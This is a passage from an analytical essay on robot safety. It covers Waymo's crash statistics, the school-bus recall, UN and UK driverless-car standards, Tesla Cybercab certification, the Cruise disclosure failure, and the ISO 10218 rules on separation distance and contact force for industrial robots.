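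The average may also hide differences between the people at risk. IIHS's sample included three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers. With so few cases, the true rate could have been anywhere from less than half the human rate to more than three times it. Waymo's much larger sample shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists and 93% fewer with pedestrians. These results are important because cyclists and pedestrians are the people most likely to bear the risk without riding in the taxis. Hansson's condition requires that a risk work to the advantage of those exposed to it, and Waymo has a good case that it meets this condition on city streets.

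Waymo also pools the miles driven by every version of its software. This makes the results more precise, but the latest version might have very different flaws from the one that drove most of the miles. A bad update introduced after 270 million miles would barely change the overall average during its first million miles.

### How many miles without a death

The calculation used earlier for the hospital robot is known as the rule of three. If a fleet has driven T miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/T. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it does no worse, a fleet would need to drive

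3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, and it adds about 50 million every quarter, so it would have reached that distance in July.

However, the national rate is a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. A better comparison comes from IIHS's data for the city streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, where 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does no worse than this.

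Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo car before the end of 2024. But 50 million miles without a fatal crash show only that the rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, which is almost three times the human rate. Waymo has driven far more since then, and whether its rate can be shown to be no worse than the human one now depends on how many of its crashes were fatal. According to Clubic, the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, so it counts them together with serious-injury crashes. That combined category contained about three crashes by June 2026, so at most about three were fatal. The table shows how many miles a fleet must drive, for each number of fatal crashes, to demonstrate a rate no worse than the human one.

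| Fatal crashes | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Against the better comparison, Waymo's 271.3 million miles are enough to show that its cars are less deadly than human drivers if they had no fatal crash or one, slightly too few if they had two, and clearly too few if they had three. Having too few miles would not mean that the cars are deadlier than people. With two fatal crashes, Waymo's observed rate would be a third of the human one, but the fleet would need to drive further before anyone could rule out luck.

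### The cars that drove past school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers must stop and wait until the signals end, because a child may be about to cross the road.

Waymo described the fault in its filing with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had long programmed its cars not to obstruct certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the lights were still flashing. The rule against blocking buses had overridden the more important rule about stopping for them. ISO 21448 covers this kind of flaw in a system's intended function.

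In September a television station in Atlanta broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left past its stop arm. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations in all, and the school district in Austin recorded 19. In one Austin case, according to the district's letter as quoted by The Robot Report, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

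Waymo detected the behaviour through its own monitoring on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The Austin district said five incidents happened after Waymo had assured it the problem was fixed, though some of the cars involved may not yet have had the update.

The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to the district, the company refused, and CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that it did not explain why. In December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company knew of 12 traffic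 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

Since no car hit anyone, these violations do not appear in any of the crash rates. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* criticizes the IIHS study for counting only collisions. Even an injury would hardly have changed the average. Waymo's cars had roughly 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so if one had also hit a child getting off a bus, the rate would have risen from 0.671 to 0.675 per million miles.

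### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, two months after the update, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus coming the other way with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car stopped and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, an employee who advises the company's cars without driving them. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructed these events from video, and the board is still investigating the cause.

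This differs from the fault behind Waymo's earlier recall. The software first did what it should have, and a person then gave it permission to do something dangerous. Remote assistance is a form of human fallback, but while Uber's operator had to watch a whole journey for a rare mistake, the assistant, in another state, has to judge a scene she has only just begun to look at.

Waymo could design its cars to make such an error less harmful. Waiting for a bus unnecessarily delays the passenger by a minute, whereas going when the car should have waited may kill a child. The car should therefore need stronger evidence than one person's "No" before it goes, such as a second assistant's agreement or its own detection that the stop arm has folded away. This stricter rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic behind a parked bus, but that is worth accepting near children.

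Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the assistant had answered. This is relevant to whether Waymo's cars make bus stops more dangerous, though it doesn't excuse the assistant.

### Did the repair work?

When Waymo announced the recall, it said the new software had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

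NHTSA's comparison also doesn't show that the software update failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update. If NHTSA's count runs to November 2026, it covers roughly nine months of school after the update, while the fleet was growing. In that case, the rate of violations could have fallen by three quarters and most violations would still have happened after the update. To measure the change, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met stopped buses, a figure it requested in December 2025. The public can't do the calculation because the total number of incidents has not been published, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

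The later incidents show that the update did not end the violations. Waymo's evidence that the violations have since stopped is also weak, because police issue a citation only if somebody records the car and complains. Waymo's case would be more convincing if it published how many stopped buses its cars met each month and how many they passed illegally. The cars' cameras should make most of this possible.

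### A child in Santa Monica, flooded streets and closed lanes

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is asking whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously, given the children, crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. The agency does not assume that the car could have stopped in time. Waymo's statistics include this as one injury crash, regardless of how well the car drove.

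Waymo has also recalled more than 3,000 cars because its software let some of them drive into standing water. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas for this reason, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. That month it also stopped using freeways because its cars had failed to recognise closed ramps and road works, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix this.

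The cars returned to the freeways in the summer, but the correction did not last. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes how three of them entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway trips in its other markets but kept operating on ordinary streets.

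### Does a good average excuse a known fault?

The argument for leniency is that these cars probably prevent hundreds of injuries. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept how many people human drivers kill. If regulators had taken the whole fleet off the road because of the school bus incidents, many passengers would have gone back to more dangerous cars.

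This argument even gives some support to Waymo's refusal to stop driving at school times. In the first half of 2026, its cars drove about 57,000 miles a day in Austin. If an eighth of those miles were driven when children travel to and from school, and average human drivers would have driven all of them instead, a suspension would have led to about one additional injury crash every ten school weeks, at Waymo's 2025 injury rates for Austin. The district recorded 19 violations in about three months, or roughly 15 in ten weeks. The suspension would therefore have prevented more injury crashes than it caused only if more than one in 15 violations would have injured someone, which seems unlikely. Injuries from violations might have been worse than average, and Waymo's fleet was probably smaller in 2025, but neither correction would obviously reverse the result.

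However, Waymo had options between suspending the service and carrying on as before. The fault appeared with the August software, so the company could have considered returning to the previous version until it had a repair, unless that version had worse faults. It could also have programmed its cars to stay behind or opposite a school bus until the bus left, or planned routes around bus stops at certain hours. Any of these measures would have kept most of the benefit of the service. The comparison with human drivers does not justify rejecting them, for the same reason that it did not justify leaving an affordable sensor out of a robotaxi.

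The burden of correcting a known software fault is also unusually small relative to the danger, because one repair can be applied to the whole fleet. Waymo updated every affected car within two weeks in November 2025. Repeated incidents also let the company estimate the probability of harm, which Hand's formula requires, much better than it could before release. Even if a developer could reasonably have missed the fault in August, it had much less excuse for leaving it uncorrected in October.

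Waymo says that its crash rates measure the effect of its cars on road safety, and that its safety case has to establish whether the cars are safe enough to release. Such a case depends partly on the company's ability to find and repair faults. Waymo found the school-bus fault itself, and quickly. But the violations after the update and the return of the road-works problem count against the claim that it can repair faults, even though nobody was hurt.

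The DMV's order sensibly restricts Waymo on the roads where the fault recurred and leaves it free to operate on city streets, where there is good evidence that it reduces injuries. That evidence is a poor reason to lift the restriction, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. The department says it will reconsider once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

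## The standard of the careful and competent driver

California barred Waymo's cars from freeways only after they had repeatedly failed there. A regulator that wants to decide before release has no such record, so it has to define how well the agent must drive. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. A week earlier, the British government had published draft principles for authorising such cars. Both compare the agent with an imaginary human driver who is competent and careful.

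### What the UN rules require

The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported. Japan and the European Union apply the 1958 treaty. Its members recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a car approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, under which each country decides whether to turn the rules into law. The UN official responsible for the drafting group expects the rules to take effect in January 2027.

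According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules cover systems that do all the driving within their operating limits, even if they sometimes ask a person to take over. The rules do not cover driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot.

An ordinary vehicle standard specifies a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum stopping distance. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft UN rules set no numerical performance requirements, only general ones, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The rules mainly rely on requiring manufacturers to show that their cars are safe.

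Manufacturers must run a safety management system to find and control risks throughout a vehicle's life, and the system must have regular internal and independent audits. Uber's self-driving unit would probably have failed such an audit before the Tempe crash.

Manufacturers must also test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulation is a credible guide to reality. Draft guidance on the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that follows vehicle regulation, allows assessors to run their own tests at or beyond a car's operating limits. The people who try out the system should include non-engineers. If the system helps to cause a collision during testing, the manufacturer has to show before approval that it has dealt with the causes.

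The results go into a safety case, which an authority reviews. After release, manufacturers must monitor their cars, report significant safety events, and store data on board that investigators can retrieve.

All this has to show that the car's safety is "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Proposed guidance would have manufacturers explain how they apply this phrase, and would not presume any approach to be better than another, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. One company might compare its crash record with that of sober drivers, while another might model how soon an attentive driver would have braked. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a slow delivery van and a motorway lorry need different comparisons. But a company can choose whichever comparison makes its car look safest, and an authority with little expertise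 may not notice. Because one approval lets a company sell in many markets, companies also have a reason to apply to the least demanding authority.

The drafters have postponed some hard problems. They list remote assistance among the topics that the first version does not address, so the rules offer little protection against a mistake like the one Waymo's assistant made about the Austin school bus. Another problem is end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Japan warns in a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's mistakes or trace their causes. A manufacturer that can't find out why its car crashed will struggle to prove that it has dealt with the cause.

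### A safety case for one turn

Suppose a robotaxi in a country where people drive on the right has to turn left at a junction without a green arrow, so it must find a gap in the oncoming traffic. The developer claims that, on lit city streets with a 30 mph limit and no snow, the car makes this turn at least as safely as a competent and careful driver.

The argument divides this claim into smaller ones that must all be true. The car has to detect oncoming vehicles early enough, predict when they will arrive, go only if the gap is long enough, and give way to anyone crossing the street it is entering.

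If a turn across oncoming traffic takes 5 seconds and the developer wants 2 seconds to spare, the gap must be at least 7 seconds. An oncoming vehicle at 30 mph covers 94 metres in 7 seconds. A careful driver knows that some people speed, so the developer designs for 45 mph, which requires a clear view of 141 metres. If a parked van limits the view to 100 metres, a vehicle doing 45 mph could appear just as the turn begins and arrive 5 seconds later, as the turn ends. The car therefore needs a rule for blocked views, such as edging forward or taking another route.

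Here is what the developer might offer for each smaller claim, and what an assessor might still doubt.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects vehicles 141 metres away | Track tests with cars and motorcycles, by day and night | A motorcycle may be hidden behind a van |
| It predicts their arrival to within half a second | Recordings from thousands of real junctions | Some drivers speed up when they see a car waiting to turn |
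| It accepts only gaps of 7 seconds or more | A million simulated turns | Real drivers may be less predictable than simulated ones |
| It gives way to people crossing | Track tests with moving dummies, supervised road tests | The software may misclassify someone pushing a bicycle |

Suppose the car also makes 3,000 of these turns on real roads, with a supervisor, and never forces an oncoming driver to brake hard. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the car forces hard braking in fewer than 1 in 1,000 turns. But a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each make 20 such turns a day could then force someone to brake hard up to 20 times a day. The developer therefore has to rely on simulation for much of the claim, and should stage some of the simulated turns on a track to check that the results agree.

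After release, the developer can count how often oncoming drivers brake hard, then keep its cars away from the junctions where this happens most. Near misses give an earlier warning than crashes because there are more of them. The European Commission tested several warning signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One of them, the time left before two vehicles would collide, scored 0.83 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the recordings were of human drivers, and driverless cars may get into trouble in other ways.

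Software updates can also undermine a safety case. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after the company changed how its cars predicted other people's movements, and a similar change here could invalidate the evidence in the table's second row.

### Britain's choice among three standards

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated cars to have both type approval and authorisation before release. Type approval covers technical standards and will include the UN rules. For authorisation, the transport secretary must decide whether the car can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it, guided by a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, these principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without the cars. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles*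 (2026) sets out a draft of the principles for consultation.

In a four-year review of the law, the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart considered three safety standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. On the imaginary roads described earlier, the average driver causes 10 deaths per billion kilometres, a careful driver causes 6 and the robotaxi causes 8. The robotaxi would therefore meet the average-driver standard but fail the other two, since the fault-accident standard, taken literally, allows no deaths for which the car is at fault.

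Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they were otherwise divided. The Scottish Law Commission records the view that all three standards were too low. The Commissions recommended that the transport secretary set the standard.

The previous government proposed a "competent and careful" standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. The present government's draft keeps it as a minimum, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The department argues that this standard already demands more than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted, and it cites Waymo's crash rates as evidence that driverless cars can exceed that average. It also says that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that adding requirements to the UN rules would delay the cars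 and their benefits.

### Behaviour or crash statistics

The draft sets out ten principles of good driving. For example, a car should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, and take particular care around pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people. The department considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It rejected this because British trials will be too small to show whether a car meets the target, some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and crash figures are available only after the decision to authorise.

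These reasons are stronger for deaths than for ordinary crashes. A one-year trial of 100 cars driving 50,000 miles each would cover 5 million miles. At the rates the American insurers' institute found for human drivers in Waymo's cities, people would have about 20 police-reportable crashes over that distance, but only about 0.1 vehicles would be in a fatal crash. If the trial cars had only six police-reportable crashes, the difference would be very unlikely to be luck, though the trial would show nothing about deaths. The government could therefore require crash statistics from a trial before it authorises a large fleet, as long as it had a fair British benchmark.

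A behavioural standard catches faults that crash rates miss, such as driving past stopped school buses. Waymo's cars did this, and an inspector would not need to wait for an injury to see that they had broken the law. After a single collision, an investigator can also use the standard to judge whether the car drove as a careful person would have.

The department also assumes that the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers if each car behaves carefully in its tests, which is less certain. A driving examiner can judge a person in under an hour partly because people share basic abilities that no one needs to test. Any learner who sees a woman walking across the road knows that she is still moving even if she starts to look more like a cyclist. Uber's software lost track of her direction each time it reclassified her. An examiner would have discovered this only if somebody had crossed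 in an awkward place during the test. The Act partly allows for this problem by requiring the government to assess the fleet's performance every year.

### Too low, too vague or too slow

Those who think the standard is too low point out that driverless cars can do things people can't. Suppose a child runs out 20 metres ahead of a car at 30 mph. A careful driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels all 20 metres before braking and hits the child at full speed. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops after about 17 metres. If its developer slowed its reactions to save money on computing, it might still match a careful human, yet kill a child it could have saved. Standards for trains and aircraft already demand more than careful human performance, as several people said in responses that the Department for Transport summarised separately.

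This is a good reason to treat the careful driver as a minimum, but not a reason for regulators to refuse every car that only meets it, since such a car would still be safer than most of the drivers it replaces. Hand's formula can address the slow computer, because a developer that leaves out a cheap improvement may be negligent even if its car is authorised.

The complaint that the phrase is vague is stronger. Participants in six public workshops the department commissioned moderately supported the standard but often found it ambiguous. Regulators can make it more precise by borrowing from existing tests of human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, for instance, is considering an assessment of lane-keeping systems that defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to begin training as a driving examiner. The British draft also says that any comparison with human drivers should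 use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, which would stop a company from comparing its car with the average driver.

The draft's wording on fairness is looser. Developers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so a smaller increase might be acceptable. Hansson's condition is stricter, because a cyclist whose street becomes slightly more dangerous is worse off even if the increase is proportionate.

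Some companies worry more about delay. Industry respondents argued that a higher standard would be unrealistic and inconsistent with the UN rules, and one feared that overcautious cars would provoke human drivers to drive aggressively. But delay leads to more deaths only if the cars are safer than the drivers they would replace, and other respondents objected that the government already relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases, without enough independent scrutiny.

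### Tesla certifies its own car

The United States does not approve cars before sale. NHTSA writes federal safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and the agency can investigate afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified them under all applicable standards. The agency opened an inquiry the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

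NHTSA is examining how far the Cybercab's certification depended on Tesla's view that some standards do not apply to such a car. It also asked whether Tesla had temporarily installed human controls for the certification, and it wants answers by 30 September, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026). Vehicles that don't meet the standards need an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla's engineering chief has said this limit would not apply to the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable interpretation under which the car complies, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*.

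Brooks may be right about the law, but the dispute is more about equipment than driving. A mirror is of little use in a car with cameras and no driver. A Model Y robotaxi, which has the usual controls, could meet every federal standard and still drive badly, because no federal standard covers how well the software drives. NHTSA has started work on eight changes to its standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). These changes could make it easier to sell cars like the Cybercab without establishing whether they drive safely.

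Self-certification is fast, so Waymo could gather evidence over millions of miles while other countries were still drafting their rules. But NHTSA usually acts only after the public has been exposed to a fault, and the permit requirements that might prevent this vary by state.

No federal rule yet requires a safety case. The United States voted for the UN rules, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that finds it can't adopt such rules only has to give notice and state the reason. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy them into law. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is easier for a stopping distance than for a safety case. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over self-driving cars and is meant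 to replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance for developers, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

### What Cruise left out

Whatever the rules, regulators depend on companies to tell them the truth, because the companies hold the recordings and test results. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, failed to do this after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran into her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. A careful driver would have stayed where he was and got out to look.

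Cruise told journalists about the human driver but not about the dragging. The next day, its staff met officials from NHTSA and California's DMV. The DMV later said it had seen only a video that ended with the car's first stop, while Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had intended to play the full video for regulators. Internet problems interfered with some of the showings, and the staff did not point out the dragging themselves. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

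The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, and admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis that December.

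Cruise might have recovered if it had given a full and prompt account, because the human driver had caused the first collision and Cruise could correct the fault in its software. By leaving out the dragging, Cruise kept the DMV from judging how dangerous the rest of the fleet was. Until the DMV obtained the full video about ten days later, it let other cars with the same software keep driving without knowing what they might do to a person trapped underneath.

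The two penalties totaled $2 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits did far more damage, so a regulator that can withdraw permission gives companies a much stronger reason to be honest than one that can only impose fines of this size. British law adds a personal reason, since the 2024 Act makes it a crime to give false safety information about a self-driving car or to withhold it. Some respondents in Britain also wanted compulsory reporting of near misses and minor incidents, because they feared that companies would deliberately leave them out. The UN rules require onboard data to be protected against tampering, but this would have helped the DMV only if it could obtain the whole recording without relying on Cruise to play it.

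## Industrial robots, from fenced arms to humanoids

Factories have traditionally used fences to keep robots and people apart, which a city can't do with robotaxis and pedestrians. A fence doesn't protect workers who have to go inside it to install, repair or inspect the robot. In Goseong, South Korea, a robot killed a man during such an inspection on 7 November 2023.

### A death at a packing plant

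The man was in his forties and worked for a company that installs industrial robots. Two robots at the plant lifted boxes of peppers and other vegetables onto pallets. He was checking a sensor at about 7:45 p.m. when a robot's gripper caught him, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. The robot pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death after confusing him with box of vegetables* reported that problems with the sensor had already delayed a test run by two days.

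Early reports, including The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), suggested that the robot had failed to tell the worker from a box. The police soon disputed this, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). Security footage showed him holding a box near the robot, and an officer said the box had probably triggered it. The head of the investigation said the robot had no advanced AI and only moved boxes onto pallets.

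If the police are right, better recognition of boxes would not have saved him, because the sensor may have correctly recognised a box. It was meant to start the robot moving when a box arrived. A protective sensor stops the robot when a person comes near, and engineers design it so that the robot also stops if the sensor fails.

A fence would not have saved him either if his work required him to be inside it. The safest way to work inside is to cut the robot's power and lock the power switch off, but a technician often can't test a sensor without power. If the robot has to move, it should move slowly, and only while the technician holds down a switch. The current international standard limits this reduced speed to 250 mm per second. At that speed, a gripper takes two seconds to reach someone half a metre away.

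The police were also looking into human error. But someone testing a box sensor will naturally hold a box in front of it, and whoever designed the inspection procedure should have expected this. Eight months earlier, a robot at a car-parts factory in Gunsan had crushed and seriously injured another worker who was examining it.

### What ISO 10218 protects against

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO (2025) revised for the first time since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The revision includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for "collaborative" robots, which share a workspace with people. ISO has stopped using the term "collaborative robot" because only a particular application can be collaborative. For example, a light, slow arm that is harmless when it hands someone a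 sponge may be lethal when it hands them a knife.

The simplest protection is still a fence, with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. But a colleague could close the gate and restart the robot while someone is still inside. Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025) therefore has separate clauses on trapped people and unexpected restarts.

If people need to approach the robot often, for instance to load parts, it can use monitored standstill, in which it stops with its motors powered while a safety system checks that it stays still. Work can then resume without the delay of a full restart. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot can keep moving while a person is nearby, but it must slow down or stop before the person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person, provided that the contact is too gentle to cause injury. Workers can also guide some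 robots by hand.

All these protections depend on electronics that can fail, so engineers give each safety function a required reliability, called its performance level. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the old standard required level "d" for nearly everything, while the new one sets a default for each function. An automatic protective stop needs level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A factory group that runs 1,000 robots for 6,000 hours a year each should expect fewer than six such failures a year, and a failure injures someone only if that person is relying on the function at the time.

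Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually have to meet only level "b", which is about ten times less strict. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new edition, up from just a few in the old one.

A high performance level means that a laser scanner rarely breaks, but the integrator may still have put it where a stack of pallets blocks its view.

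### How far away is far enough

With speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person reaches it. The 2016 specification calculates the minimum distance between them as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose someone walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the standard assumption for walking speed, and the robot moves towards her at 1 m/s. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop.

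| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake: 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking: ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach past the point where the sensor detects the person | 0.85 m |
| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
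| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's measured position | 0.02 m |
| S | Minimum distance | 1.86 m |

The last three distances depend on the equipment, and the values here are only examples. C is large because many scanners sweep a beam just above the floor, which detects legs but not an outstretched arm. A camera that tracks the whole body could reduce C considerably.

A robot that slows down when someone approaches can keep working at a shorter distance. If it slows to 0.25 m/s and can stop in 0.1 seconds, the minimum distance falls to about 1.33 m. The robot could therefore work at full speed while the person is more than 1.86 m away, slow down as they come closer, and stop at 1.33 m.

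The formula is reliable only if its assumptions hold. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m in the 0.4 seconds before the faster robot stops, 0.56 m more than the formula allows. That extra distance would use up more than half of the 0.97 m margin provided by the last three terms.

### How hard a robot may hit someone

If a robot may touch people, its designers have to limit the force of contact. IBF Solutions distinguishes clamping, in which the robot traps a body part against something, from a passing blow, in which the body part can move away. These are some of the force limits from the 2016 specification.

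| Body region | Clamping | Passing blow |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No value |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |

A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of a 14 kg suitcase. There is no force value for a passing blow to the face because designers must prevent blows to the head wherever they reasonably can.

A separate limit applies to pressure because 140 N of force that is harmless from a padded arm can injure someone when applied through a screwdriver. Over a contact area of half a square centimetre, 140 N produces 280 N/cm², more than twice the breastbone limit of 120 N/cm².

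The force limits come from a review of 188 sources on injury and correspond to the least energy that could cause a minor injury such as a bruise. For the pressure limits, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adult volunteers until they began to feel pain. The specification used the 75th percentile of the results, which implies that most of the volunteers had felt pain at a lower pressure. These limits are meant to prevent injury, but some contacts within them will hurt. The specification also describes a single study as limited evidence for the pressure limits. The pressure limits may not protect older workers or people with fragile bones as well as they protect healthy adults like the volunteers.

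To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a mass behind a spring. If all the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring, the highest permissible closing speed is

v = F / √(μk), where μ = m_h × m_r / (m_h + m_r).

F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the spring, m_h the mass of the body part and m_r the robot's effective moving mass. For the chest, the specification uses 40 kg and 25,000 N/m. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg gives μ = 8 kg, so it may strike a chest at up to

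280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s.

With an effective mass of 40 kg, the limit falls to about 0.40 m/s. Robots designed for contact are therefore usually light and slow, and manufacturers still fence off robots that lift car bodies. The speed in the formula is the closing speed, so a person who walks quickly into the arm can exceed the limit even if the arm is barely moving.

### Maker, integrator and employer

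A bare robot arm has no gripper and no task. ISO calls it "partly completed machinery", and its maker can't know whether the customer will use it to stack boxes or cut meat. The maker therefore has to provide reliable safety functions, measure how quickly the arm stops, and explain its limits.

The integrator, who turns the arm into a working installation, has to assess the risks of the particular task, including what ISO (2025) calls reasonably foreseeable misuse. The integrator also chooses the gripper, positions the scanners and tests the result. The employer has to train workers, maintain the safeguards and make sure nobody disables them. The employer's duties come mainly from workplace safety law, since ISO writes the standard chiefly for makers and integrators.

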